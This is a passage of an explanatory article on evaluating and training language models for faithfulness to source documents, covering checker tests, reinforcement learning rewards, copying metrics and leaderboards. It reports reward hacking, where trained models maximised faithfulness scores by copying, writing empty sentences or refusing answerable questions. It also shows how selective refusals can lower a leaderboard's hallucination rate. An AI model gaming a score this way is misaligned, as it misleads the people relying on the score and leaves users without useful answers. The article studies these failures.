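| Error using only source words | The Golden Gate Bridge opened to traffic in 1964. | Fail | Reliance on shared wording |
| True fact missing from the source | The Golden Gate Bridge is orange. | Fail | Reliance on the checker's own knowledge |
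| Same false date in source and response | The Golden Gate Bridge opened to traffic in May 1973. | Pass | Reliance on the checker's own knowledge |
| Stock phrase alone | The document discusses | No credit | Points for empty text |

If the evaluation deliberately allows outside knowledge, the orange bridge example should pass. The stock phrase also needs testing at the end of a response that contains an error, because some metrics score whole responses.

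Counting how many of the twenty results are wrong for each edit is better than averaging the scores, since changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Comparing the size of the changes is also useful. If harmless paraphrases move the score as much as planted errors do, the metric can't be used to compare systems with different writing styles fairly.

Twenty responses are enough to find serious faults but not small ones. If the checker wrongly rejects a quarter of all paraphrases, the chance of seeing no rejections in twenty is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. If it rejects one in ten, the chance is 12%. If it rejects five of the twenty, the true rate could be from about 9% to 49%. The test can rule out a bad checker, but correcting a measured hallucination rate for checker error takes hundreds of human labels.

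## Training a model on the score

A developer who wants a model to hallucinate less can train it directly on its faithfulness score. This requires no human-written answers, because the checker can score anything the model writes. But the score also rises when a response copies more, leaves out risky claims or says almost nothing, and training can increase all three. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when training raises a score without producing the behaviour the score is meant to measure.

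### From a score to a reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes responses, a program gives each one a number called the *reward*, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. A faithfulness reward is the faithfulness score or something close to it.

With no other signal, nothing keeps the model's writing fluent or useful. Developers therefore usually add a *KL penalty* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which grows as the model moves away from its starting point. For each word, it is roughly

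penalty = β × ln(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the original model)

If training raises a word's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the penalty is β × ln 4, or about 1.39β. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original.

The training also needs a standard for what counts as a high reward, since some questions are easier than others. An older method trains a second model to predict the reward. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) instead samples several answers to the same question and compares each with the group's average, which saves memory and computation, as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) explains. The result is the answer's *advantage*:

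advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If four answers have rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.14, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first answer more probable and the last one less probable. Every word in an answer gets the same advantage, whether or not it contributed to the reward.

### An entailment reward for summaries

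Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of such a reward in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They started with T5, an 11-billion-parameter model that could already write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. An NLI model received the whole article as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis, and the reward was the logarithm of the entailment probability. They trained one version with a weak KL penalty and another with a stronger penalty and less random sampling.

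| | Before training | Stronger penalty | Weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries the NLI model accepts | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Human ratings of "supported" | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Coverage | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Density | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

After training with the weak penalty, human raters judged the summaries to be supported by the article about twice as often as before. They also rated them as more concise and better at covering the important points. Copying increased only slightly, and the density was below 1, so long copied fragments were rare. The task probably helped limit copying, because the original model had learned from journalists' summaries that rarely repeat a sentence from the article.

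The summaries did lose detail. With the weak penalty they became 18% shorter, which Roit and colleagues attribute to the model mentioning fewer details that could be wrong. With the stronger penalty, they examined 60 summaries whose NLI verdict changed during training, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27, the model had dropped a detail such as a place, a time or the reason for an arrest. The smallest model they trained, with 220 million parameters, shortened its summaries much more, to half the length of the journalists'.

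The gap between 94.7% and 56.6% also shows that training can't remove errors that the NLI model doesn't detect. Of 39 summaries that most raters found unsupported, 28 contained small additions such as a name, a number or a job title, and the NLI model had accepted most of these.

### Longer answers and stronger shortcuts

Pham and colleagues trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages and found that longer answers leave more room for copying. They prompted the models to answer in their own words and used the share of sentences that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B classified as supported as the reward. They tried plain GRPO without a KL penalty, GRPO with one, and GRPO with both a KL penalty and a penalty for copying.

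They also tried *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns from pairs of existing answers and makes the higher-scoring answer in each pair more probable. In one version of DPO, the two answers in each pair copied almost equally. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B on the ASQA questions:

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Vacuous share | Refusals | Expected answers included |
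|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Plain GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO, KL and copy penalties | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |
| DPO, pairs that copy equally | 90.4% | 44.9% | 60 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

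Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum but made the answers much worse. They shrank from 74 words to 14, and 81% of them no longer contained any authored sentences. The measured hallucination rate did not reflect this decline, falling from 12.9% to 1.1%.

After plain GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B earned a high reward with even simpler output. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward was 99.8%, but its answers included only 0.5% of the expected short answers. Copying fell to 4.6% of words, so a measure of copying alone would have missed the problem.

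The KL penalty kept Qwen's copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and emptier. In theory, no choice of β would solve this. At the optimum, training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward ÷ β). With β = 0.04, the value used here, a reward 0.1 higher makes this factor about 12 times as large. With β = 0.4, it makes the factor only 1.28 times as large. But the factor depends only on the reward, so a larger β weakens shortcuts and real improvements alike.

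To penalize copying, Pham and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the share of copied words from the reward. They set the multiple to the difference in support rates between copied sentences and sentences the model wrote itself, so that copying would no longer raise the reward on average. The share of copied words fell to 11.8%, but the model declined to answer almost two thirds of the questions. A refusal copies nothing and is usually scored as supported, so it avoids the penalty and still receives the reward.

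Some of the extra refusals were correct. Across all models and question sets, a language model judged that 79% of the refusals after GRPO with a KL penalty were on questions the passages did not answer. The copy penalty is harder to defend, because 47% of the refusals it produced were on questions the passages answered at least in part.

### Combining several imperfect metrics

Since every metric has weaknesses, another approach is to use several and trust them only when they agree. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2025), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, built training data for DPO in this way:

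1. A model writes two very similar summaries of the same document, such as its most probable and second most probable versions.
2. Two metrics score both summaries. One is SummaC-Conv, and the other, SBERTScore, measures how similar the summary's sentences are in meaning to the source's.
3. If the metrics prefer different summaries, the researchers discard the pair.
4. DPO trains the model to favour the preferred summary in each remaining pair.

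Step 3 removed between 27% and 37% of the pairs. After training, all four models scored higher on both datasets under AlignScore, a metric that was not used to choose the pairs. On the BBC articles, BART, a small older model, rose from 61.9 to 86.6, while a newer Llama model rose from 86.1 to 88.7. Discarding the disputed pairs raised AlignScore in 11 of 16 comparisons and lowered it in the other five.

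However, Ye and colleagues report no coverage, density or other measure of copying, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from copying. Both metrics used to choose the pairs compare each summary sentence with every source sentence. SBERTScore keeps only the best match, while SummaC-Conv weighs all of them. A copied sentence is identical to a source sentence, so its similarity to that sentence is perfect and its entailment probability is normally close to 1. Both metrics are therefore likely to score it highly. Requiring the two metrics to agree removes errors that only one of them makes, but it does not remove a bias they share.

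Pairing near-identical summaries probably limits the problem, since the two rarely differ much in how much they copy. But it may not remove the problem, because in experiments by Pham and colleagues, DPO raised copying from 38.8% to 44.9% of words even when the answers in each pair copied almost equally.

The evaluation doesn't resolve the question either. AlignScore, like SBERTScore, keeps the best match for each part of the summary, and the other faithfulness metric, FactCC, is known to follow density more closely than it follows human ratings. When ChatGPT compared overall quality, it preferred the summaries written after training to the starting model's in only 39% to 51% of cases, mainly because the starting model's had more detail. Ye and colleagues describe the omitted details as unnecessary, but the reward would also favour leaving out useful ones.

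*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) describes an early test of a reward for length, meant to stop the model from copying the source as its long answer. Adding the reward made no significant difference to task performance, but task performance doesn't show how much a model copies.

Combining rewards is more useful when they measure different things. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model for writing sentences that its citations supported, citing relevant sources, and including the expected answers. In one experiment, they sampled several continuations after each sentence, kept those with the highest combined reward, and trained the model on the results.

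Removing the reward for expected answers raised the share of supported sentences on ASQA from 77.7% to 79.4% and lowered the share of expected answers from 40.2% to 39.8%. On questions whose answers are lists, a measure of how many expected items the model found fell from 17.5% to 12.6%. Removing both citation rewards instead lowered the share of supported sentences on ASQA to 49.5%.

Rewarding a model for including expected answers discourages empty responses but requires a list of those answers for every training question. It doesn't discourage copying, since a copied passage can contain the answers. Huang and colleagues noticed that responses became more extractive after training but did not report by how much.

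### Crediting only authored sentences

The remedy that Pham and colleagues propose, *Authored-Sentence Credit* (ASC), changes both what earns a reward and what GRPO compares. Training works as follows:

1. The model writes eight answers to a question, and a program splits them into sentences.
2. A copied sentence, at least half of which lies in long word-for-word matches, gets a credit of 0.
3. A vacuous sentence, which the checker accepts from the question alone, also gets 0.
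4. For each remaining sentence, the checker estimates the probability *p* that the passages support it. If *p* is 0.5 or less, the credit is 0. Otherwise, it is 1 − ln *p* ÷ ln 0.5.
5. The method subtracts the mean credit of all sentences in the eight answers from each sentence's credit and divides by the standard deviation. Every word in the sentence gets this advantage.

Under the formula in step 4, a sentence with *p* = 0.55 gets a credit of 0.14, one with 0.75 gets 0.58, and one with 0.95 gets 0.93. The formula therefore favours sentences that the checker accepts with high confidence. Giving every accepted sentence a credit of 1 instead raised the authored error rate on all five question sets.

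Step 5 matters because plain GRPO gives a copied sentence the advantage of the answer around it. Suppose there are only two answers with three sentences each. Both contain two *grounded* sentences, meaning that they are authored, supported and not vacuous. The third sentence of answer A is copied, and the third sentence of answer B is unsupported. The ordinary reward is 1 for A and 0.67 for B. If the checker is certain about the supported sentences, the advantages are:

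| Sentence | GRPO | ASC |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded, in answer A | +1.00 | +0.71 |
| Copied, in answer A | +1.00 | −1.41 |
| Grounded, in answer B | −1.00 | +0.71 |
| Unsupported, in answer B | −1.00 | −1.41 |

GRPO makes the copied sentence more probable and the two grounded sentences in answer B less probable. ASC treats all four grounded sentences alike and makes the two ungrounded sentences less probable.

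The same thing happens with real answers. Pham and colleagues calculated how GRPO would change the probabilities of sentences written by the untrained models. Among sentences with a nonzero advantage, GRPO would make 72.0% of the copied ones more probable, 75.5% of the grounded ones and 58.8% of the vacuous ones. It barely distinguishes copied sentences from grounded ones.

### Results of sentence credit

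The researchers trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on questions from ASQA and RAGTruth, then tested them on these and three other question sets. They compared ASC with three methods, including a *sentence reward* that gives credit for every supported sentence, whether or not it is copied. All the methods used a KL penalty. The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's averages over the five question sets. The *authored error rate* is the share of authored sentences that a separate language model, Gemma-4-31B, classified as unsupported.

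| Training | Authored error rate | Supported authored sentences per answer | Words copied | Vacuous share | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 27.9% | 4.9% |
| GRPO | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| GRPO, copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 25.7% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 13.3% | 0.2% |

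The copy penalty produced by far the lowest error rate, but the model declined to answer four out of five questions. Both an error rate for authored sentences and a faithfulness score therefore have to be reported with a measure of how much the model still writes.

Across all 20 combinations of model and question set, ASC lowered the authored error rate by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported authored sentences by 46%. The other methods lowered the error rate by 31% to 36%, so ASC's main advantage is that models also wrote more and copied less. It was the only method that achieved all three in every combination.

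The sentence reward had a lower average error rate than ASC on the other three models, for example 4.5% against 5.4% on Qwen3.5-4B. Pham and colleagues discount most of these results because copying rose by more than their limit of three percentage points. The median rise was 3.8 points, so whether the results count depends partly on where they set the limit. When Gemma compared whole answers, it picked ASC's over the sentence reward's only 51.5% of the time, counting ties as half.

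Human annotators also found fewer errors after training, but the drop was smaller than when Gemma was the judge. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, they checked one authored sentence from Llama-3.1-8B's answer before training and one from its answer after. The share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%, a 25% reduction. When Gemma judged the same model on the same question set, the error rate fell from 27.9% to 17.4%, a 38% reduction.

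The number of supported sentences rose by 46%, but on the question sets with reference answers, the share of key points that answers covered rose only from 45.0% to 46.8%. ASC doesn't test whether a sentence is relevant. Asked about California's tax rate on lottery winnings, one trained model gave the tax rules and then explained that jackpot winners can choose between a single payment and 30 annual ones. The passage supports this, so the sentence earns credit. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that rewarding factual detail carries the same risk, since a detailed and accurate response can have little to do with the question.

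A close paraphrase also earns full credit if it avoids enough long matches. One passage says that Linux is "very much like UNIX" and "has become very popular over the last several years". The untrained Qwen3.5-9B wrote that it "has become increasingly popular", and the ASC version wrote that it is "very similar to UNIX" and "has gained significant popularity". Word-for-word matches cover 11 of the 21 words in the untrained model's sentence, so it counts as copied. They cover 10 of the 21 words in the ASC version's sentence, because it has "popularity" instead of "popular", so it counts as authored.

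This was not a general pattern. The share of authored sentences just below the copying limit fell from 11.3% to 9.2% after training with ASC, and very close paraphrases became rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations. But longer training could still exploit this weakness, since nothing in the method prevents it, and the experiments used each question only once in training.

ASC also discourages correct refusals. A refusal usually earns no credit, and the trained models answered most of the questions the original models had rightly declined. On 181 such questions, Gemma preferred the original refusal about two thirds of the time. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for justified refusals. Until someone tests that, ASC is a poor choice for a system that often retrieves passages that don't contain the answer. It is unclear whether the results hold for models with more than 9 billion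 parameters.

### Training a model to copy more

By contrast, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, train models to copy more, with medicine as their main example. They argue that paraphrasing can introduce errors, that a copied sentence lets readers see the evidence directly, and that a model that copies is less likely to replace what the source says with something it learned in training.

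For each question, a model writes three ordinary answers and three that copy heavily from the source. One of the copying methods only selects and orders source sentences, another adds short transitions between them, and the third revises a draft until it copies enough. The researchers filter the answers by faithfulness, copying, relevance and fluency, and a language model ranks those that remain. The researchers then use DPO to train the model to prefer the best answer that copies heavily.

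This training used only 365 questions and greatly improved results on FaithEval, a set of science questions whose passages support false answers. Llama-3-8B chose the answer in the passage 92.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the best competing method, which used 18,000 examples. Across the three models tested, the lead over the best competing method ranged from 12.2 to 24.5 percentage points.

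Two things complicate the comparison. Of the 365 training questions, 241 came from FaithEval itself, although the researchers removed them from the test. The method also beat all competitors that had not trained on ConFiQA, another dataset, when tested there, so the training did generalize. The researchers also ended the preferred response with the correct answer, where they had one, and ended other high-copying responses with wrong answers. The model may therefore have learned to trust the passage from these endings as well as from the copying.

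FaithEval also tests only whether a model picks the right option, so it doesn't measure how well a model writes a useful long answer. Strict copying sometimes made the text less fluent. One measure of this is *perplexity*, which is how improbable a text is under another language model. When Mistral-7B wrote answers by selecting and ordering source sentences, their average perplexity was 47, compared with 27 for its ordinary answers. Answers from the method that revised drafts averaged 21. Long and colleagues also warn that copying can reproduce errors and bias in the source.

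Training a model to copy makes sense when the wording matters and the answer is already in one place, as with a drug dose, a contract clause or a safety instruction. Copying also suits sources that are more recent or more reliable than what the model learned in training. Training the model to write its own sentences based on the source makes more sense when an answer has to combine several passages, explain something to a beginner or leave out most of a long document.

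A system that quotes its source still needs a reward for choosing the right sentences. Pham and colleagues write that plain faithfulness rewards already serve applications that prefer quotations, but their own results suggest otherwise. Plain GRPO made Qwen3.5-9B copy, and its answers then included only 27.6% of the expected short answers, compared with 45.5% before training.

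## Comparing systems that copy to different degrees

Whether a system should lose credit for copying depends on what its readers need. Someone searching a contract for the notice period wants the clause itself, while a parent who asks for an explanation for an eight-year-old has little use for a paragraph copied from an encyclopaedia. Anyone comparing two systems should therefore decide how much copying the task calls for, preferably before looking at the scores.

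### What readers gain and lose

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, put 1,450 questions to each of four commercial search assistants. Annotators rated how helpful each answer was and checked whether its citations supported its sentences. For supported sentences, the researchers also used BLEU, a word-overlap score with a maximum of 100, to measure how closely the wording followed the cited page.

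| | Accurate citations | Similarity to cited page | Helpfulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 44.1 | 4.34 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7% | 22.3 | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 30.0 | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 28.6 | 4.62 |

Citation accuracy was negatively correlated with helpfulness (−0.96) and positively correlated with closeness of copying (0.80). Liu and colleagues suggest that copying makes citations more accurate and answers less helpful, because copied text nearly always matches its source but may not answer the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat cited its sources accurately but copied statements about biological evolution, which was the wrong subject.

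The explanation is plausible, but with only four systems, two unrelated measures would show a correlation of 0.80 or stronger, in either direction, about one time in five. The link between copying and accuracy also depends entirely on Bing Chat. Among the other three, perplexity.ai had the wording least similar to its sources and the most accurate citations.

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, isolated the effect of wording better by comparing several versions of the same answer. GPT-4 first answered a question using word-for-word quotations, in quotation marks, from a set of passages. It then rewrote that answer in three ways:

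- The *paraphrased* version kept all the information but changed the wording.
- The *entailed* version could leave things out and draw conclusions, but could add nothing that the quotations didn't support.
- The *abstractive* version could also add information from elsewhere.

Annotators judged the answers to 480 questions and timed themselves as they checked whether the citations supported each sentence. Checking a paraphrased sentence took over 40% longer than checking a quoted one. Readers checking a quotation only need to make sure that it isn't out of context, but those checking a paraphrase also have to compare its meaning with the source's.

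Readers found the quoted answers less useful, however. Paraphrasing helped somewhat, and the entailed versions helped considerably more, partly because they were shorter, averaging 33 words compared with 57 for the quoted versions and 60 for the paraphrased ones. One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer listed four facts about the films and their directors, the paraphrased answer reworded all four, and only the entailed answer gave a direct "No".

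The benefit of new wording varied with the type of question. For medical questions and questions that required combining several facts, paraphrasing barely changed usefulness, while condensing helped. When questions asked for an explanation suited to a child of about eight, each step away from the source's wording helped. For example, the quoted answer about the governance of the Episcopal Church used the words "bicameral" and "synodical", which few children know.

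Worledge and colleagues recommend quotation for high-stakes work where the source is already in a suitable form, such as finding legal documents, and free rewriting for low-stakes work such as brainstorming. The hardest tasks are those where errors are serious and the text has to change, such as simplifying a patient's medical records. For these they recommend paraphrased or entailed answers, but they found no version that was both easy to check and highly useful.

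These results support *marked* quotation. If a summary copies source sentences without marking them, readers can't see which words are the source's, so they can't check it as quickly. The study didn't test unmarked copying, which is what coverage and density usually detect in summaries. Quoting systems will all have faithfulness scores close to the maximum, so a fair comparison should check whether they mark and cite their quotations and choose the right ones.

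### Effective faithfulness

When the task calls for new wording, the useful comparison is between systems that copy the same amount. Real systems rarely do, so Ladhak and colleagues compare each one with an artificial control that has the same coverage, which is the share of output words in fragments shared with the source. They define *effective faithfulness* as the system's faithfulness minus the control's.

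They build the controls as follows:

1. Measure the coverage of every reference summary in the training data.
2. Divide the training examples into four groups, from the least copying to the most.
3. Fine-tune the same language model, BART, separately on each group, without doing anything to improve faithfulness.
4. Have all four models summarise the same 200 articles, and have three people judge whether the article supports each summary.
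5. Plot each model's average coverage against the percentage of judgements that were "supported", and join the four points.

The resulting line, the *control curve*, estimates how faithful a system would be if it did nothing but copy more or less. These are the four points for Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from the first sentence of a news article:

| Control model | Coverage | Faithfulness |
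|---|---|---|
| Least copying | 50.25% | 71.83% |
| Second group | 60.57% | 79.50% |
| Third group | 73.64% | 86.67% |
| Most copying | 86.94% | 89.17% |

Faithfulness rises by 17 points from the model that copies least to the one that copies most, although none of the models was trained specifically to avoid errors. The increase is steep at first and then levels off, so extra copying helps a very abstractive system much more than one that already copies most of its words.

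One of the methods that Ladhak and colleagues tested was *Loss Truncation*, which drops the training examples that the model finds hardest to predict. It scored 87.17%, compared with 83.33% for a baseline trained on all the data. That looks like clear progress, but its coverage was 79.55%, compared with the baseline's 76.12%. This lies between the third and fourth control models, so the control's faithfulness at the same coverage is

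86.67 + (79.55 − 73.64) ÷ (86.94 − 73.64) × (89.17 − 86.67) = 87.78

Each point on the straight line between two systems is the average result of randomly mixing their outputs in some proportion. Using the fourth model's headline for a random 44% of articles and the third model's for the rest would give, on average, a coverage of 79.55% and a faithfulness of 87.78%. This trivial mixture does slightly better than Loss Truncation.

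The same calculation gives the control's faithfulness for the other systems:

| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Control at same coverage | Effective faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE training | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |
| Selector, stricter threshold | 79.9% | 88.0% | 87.9% | +0.1 |

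In DAE training, the model learns only from the words in each reference summary that the DAE metric labels as supported. Like Loss Truncation, it beats the baseline but falls below the curve.

Extra copying alone doesn't explain Loss Truncation's improvement on Gigaword, although Ladhak and colleagues conclude that such methods improve faithfulness mainly by copying more. Loss Truncation gained 3.8 points, but raising coverage from 76.1% to 79.6% along the curve adds only about 0.6. Most of the gain came from making up the baseline's shortfall against the curve. The third control model had already done that, with less copying than the baseline, by training on examples with similar amounts of copying. The figures therefore support a weaker conclusion, that a developer could do at least as well as Loss Truncation by sorting the training data by coverage.

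Ladhak and colleagues propose a method called the *selector*. Each of the four control models writes a headline, and a version of FactCC fine-tuned on the human judgements scores each one. The selector outputs the headline with the least copying among those that pass a threshold. It was slightly more faithful than the baseline even though its coverage was 11.5 points lower. With a stricter threshold, it copied more and its advantage over the control almost disappeared.

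When the researchers used the human judgements to choose among the four headlines, faithfulness reached 98.0% with a coverage of 63.6%. At least one of the four models had written a supported headline for almost every article, so a better checker could bring larger gains.

With 200 headlines per system, each faithfulness figure has a standard error of about 1.5 to 2.5 points, depending on how often the three annotators agreed. The control curve is also uncertain. On this dataset alone, the selector's 2.5-point lead over the curve could therefore be due to chance, but the selector was also above the curve on WikiHow, a dataset of instructions.

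A control curve can reflect summary length as well as copying. The Gigaword groups have headlines of nearly equal length, but in WikiHow the reference summaries average 7.6 words in the group with the least copying and 5.5 in the group with the most. A shorter summary has fewer details that could be wrong, so part of the rise in the WikiHow curve may be due to length.

The method needs training data that vary in how much they copy, and a model that developers can fine-tune. The control also has to match the systems under test. A current language model would probably lie far above a curve from BART, which has only 406 million parameters, just because it is a better model. If outsiders can't fine-tune a commercial model, the nearest substitute is to prompt it for more or less copying, much as Worledge and colleagues did with GPT-4.

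### Putting abstractiveness into the score

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, vary the copying of a single trained model instead. (Their "factuality" means support from the source, so it is faithfulness in the sense used here.) As the model chooses its words, their program multiplies the probability of the summary by a penalty for each fragment copied from the source:

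penalty = 2^(−n² ÷ h²)

Here n is the length of the fragment in words, and h sets the strength of the penalty. With h = 4, a copied four-word fragment halves the probability, and an eight-word fragment divides it by 16. Two separate four-word fragments only divide it by four, so the penalty mainly discourages long copies. Using the inverse of the penalty rewards copying.

The MINT score measures how much a summary's wording differs from the source, from 0% for a pure copy to 100% for entirely new wording. It is 1 minus the harmonic mean of five overlap measures. Four are the shares of the summary's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the source. The fifth is the length of the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the summary. The fifth measure detects copied sentences in which the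 system has replaced a few words with synonyms. Density and the five-word test can miss these sentences.

Annotators judged 600 summaries at each of 17 settings. For the model trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, faithfulness fell from 94.8% to 76.7% as abstractiveness rose from 9.7% to 70.8%. The model and the articles were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that rewording causes errors. The drop may overstate the effect of rewording, because the penalty pushes the model towards words it assigns lower probability, which may itself cause some of the errors.

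Four models trained on different data also differed in faithfulness at the same level of abstractiveness. *F@50* is a model's faithfulness at 50% abstractiveness, estimated from a straight line fitted to its results.

| Training data | Abstractiveness, no penalty | Faithfulness, no penalty | F@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 17.6% | 91.2% | 84.4% |
| Multi-News, first 800 words | 37.0% | 73.5% | 68.9% |
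| Multi-News, first 500 words | 45.9% | 66.5% | 64.4% |
| BBC (XSum) | 80.8% | 45.3% | 56.7% |

The first and last models are 46 points apart without the penalty and 28 points apart at equal abstractiveness. Copying therefore explains part of the CNN model's advantage, but most of it has other causes, probably including the unsupported details in the BBC reference summaries. The BBC model's F@50 is less certain than the others because it is extrapolated. Even with a strong reward for copying, that model's abstractiveness never fell below 55.8%.

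Dreyer and colleagues also propose a single adjusted score for systems that can't use the penalty:

adjusted score = (2 × faithfulness + abstractiveness) ÷ 3

This can change a ranking. The table shows three of the five models that they tested on CNN and Daily Mail articles:

| Model | Faithfulness | Abstractiveness | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGConv | 92.5% | 5.5% | 63.5 |
| BART | 91.2% | 16.8% | 66.4 |
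| BertSum | 90.0% | 14.1% | 64.7 |

PGConv is the most faithful of the three, but it copies almost everything and has the lowest adjusted score. BART is only slightly less faithful than PGConv, so it is a reasonable choice when readers want new wording.

In other cases, the adjusted score is misleading, because two extra points of abstractiveness always make up for one lost point of faithfulness. A system that copies everything correctly scores (2 × 100 + 0) ÷ 3 = 66.7. So does a system that uses only new words and is unfaithful half the time, since (2 × 50 + 100) ÷ 3 is also 66.7. Few readers would consider these two equally good. The same problem occurs with real data. The strongest penalty raised the CNN model's adjusted score from 66.7 to 74.7, while the share of unfaithful summaries grew from 8.8% to 23.3%.

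Dreyer and colleagues chose the weights by convention and acknowledge that no correct weights exist. They also found that readers don't always prefer less copying. Annotators compared the informativeness and coherence of summaries written with and without a moderate penalty on copying. They preferred the penalised summaries for CNN and Daily Mail articles and the unpenalised ones for BBC articles, while the results for Multi-News were mixed. Reporting faithfulness and abstractiveness as two numbers avoids the choice of weights. F@50 and the control curve are harder to produce, but they compare systems at equal copying without treating copying itself as a fault.

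### What public leaderboards report

Most people who compare language models on faithfulness use a public leaderboard, and none of these methods appears on the two best-known ones.

Vectara's current leaderboard counts a summary as hallucinated if the HHEM checker scores it below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. As of the May 2026 update, Vectara was using version 2.3 of the checker, which may behave differently from the open version that others can run.

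CodingFleet's *ai model hallucination rates 2026* (2026) reproduces some of the results from that month:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% |
| GLM-5 | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% |

Among the three Claude models, Haiku, the smallest, has the lowest rate and Opus, the largest, has the highest. With more than 7,700 articles, the 2.2-point gap between them is too large to be chance, but it could still come from the checker. If HHEM wrongly rejected about 2.4% more of Opus's supported summaries than of Haiku's, the two models could be equally faithful. That could happen if Haiku copies more than Opus.

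Vectara's prompt tells models to limit summaries to 20% of the article's length, but Vectara describes no penalty for exceeding that limit. The average summary length is little help in spotting violations, because the articles range from about 50 to 24,000 words and the average depends mostly on the longest.

Vectara calculates a model's hallucination rate only from the articles the model agrees to summarise, and lists its answer rate separately. Its chart of the top 25 models at launch included only those with an answer rate of at least 95%. Refusals can still matter above that threshold. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 10% of all 7,700 articles, including half of the hardest 385. Declining those 385 would leave its answer rate at 95% and lower its hallucination rate to 7.9%, a drop about as large as the gap between Haiku and Opus.

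Harder articles have separated the models better. On the older leaderboard, the best models had almost no room left to improve. AntGroup's Finix-S1-32B led in August 2025 with a hallucination rate of 0.6%, and several others were below 1%, according to a copy on Ecosyste.ms. But harder articles don't remove the advantage of copying, and may increase it if paraphrasing a technical manual causes more errors than paraphrasing a news story.

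A column for copying would be easy to add, because computing coverage and density requires only the article and the summary, with no model or human labels. But Vectara would have to add the column, because the articles aren't public.

FACTS Grounding, Google DeepMind's benchmark of long answers about documents, is stricter about short answers and refusals, because a response also has to address the request. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the judges check this before checking whether the document supports the response. The original version used language models from three companies as judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), which reduces the effect of any one judge's tendency to favour models from its own family.

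The two leaderboards leave different gaps:

| | Vectara's leaderboard | FACTS Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Excluded from the rate, shown as the answer rate | Fail if they don't address the request |
| Short, empty responses | Visible only in the average length | Fail if they don't address the request |
| Copied responses | Count as faithful | Pass if they address the request |
| Reported measure of copying | None | None |

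The first check stops a system from passing by copying a supported passage that doesn't answer the question. If someone asks why a company's revenue fell, a copied paragraph about the company's history will fail. But a copied paragraph that gives the reasons can pass both checks, and would then count the same as an explanation in new words. That is fine for many requests, but it becomes a problem when a developer uses the result to predict how well a model will explain or combine documents.

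A second version of FACTS Grounding, with improved judges, is now one of four parts of a larger suite that also tests factual recall, use of a search engine, and answering questions about images. Google DeepMind (2025) averages accuracy across the four parts to get the overall FACTS score. At launch, Gemini 3 Pro led with 68.8%. A 10-point gain on grounding alone would raise the overall score by only 2.5 points, so the grounding score is a better measure of faithfulness to a document. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists grounding scores for 13 models, with an average of 70.2% and a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in first place at 87.8%. These models are older, so the list is little help in choosing a current one.

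### A procedure for comparing two systems

A developer choosing between two systems can do better than a leaderboard, because the developer has both systems' responses and knows what readers need. The following procedure needs no control models:

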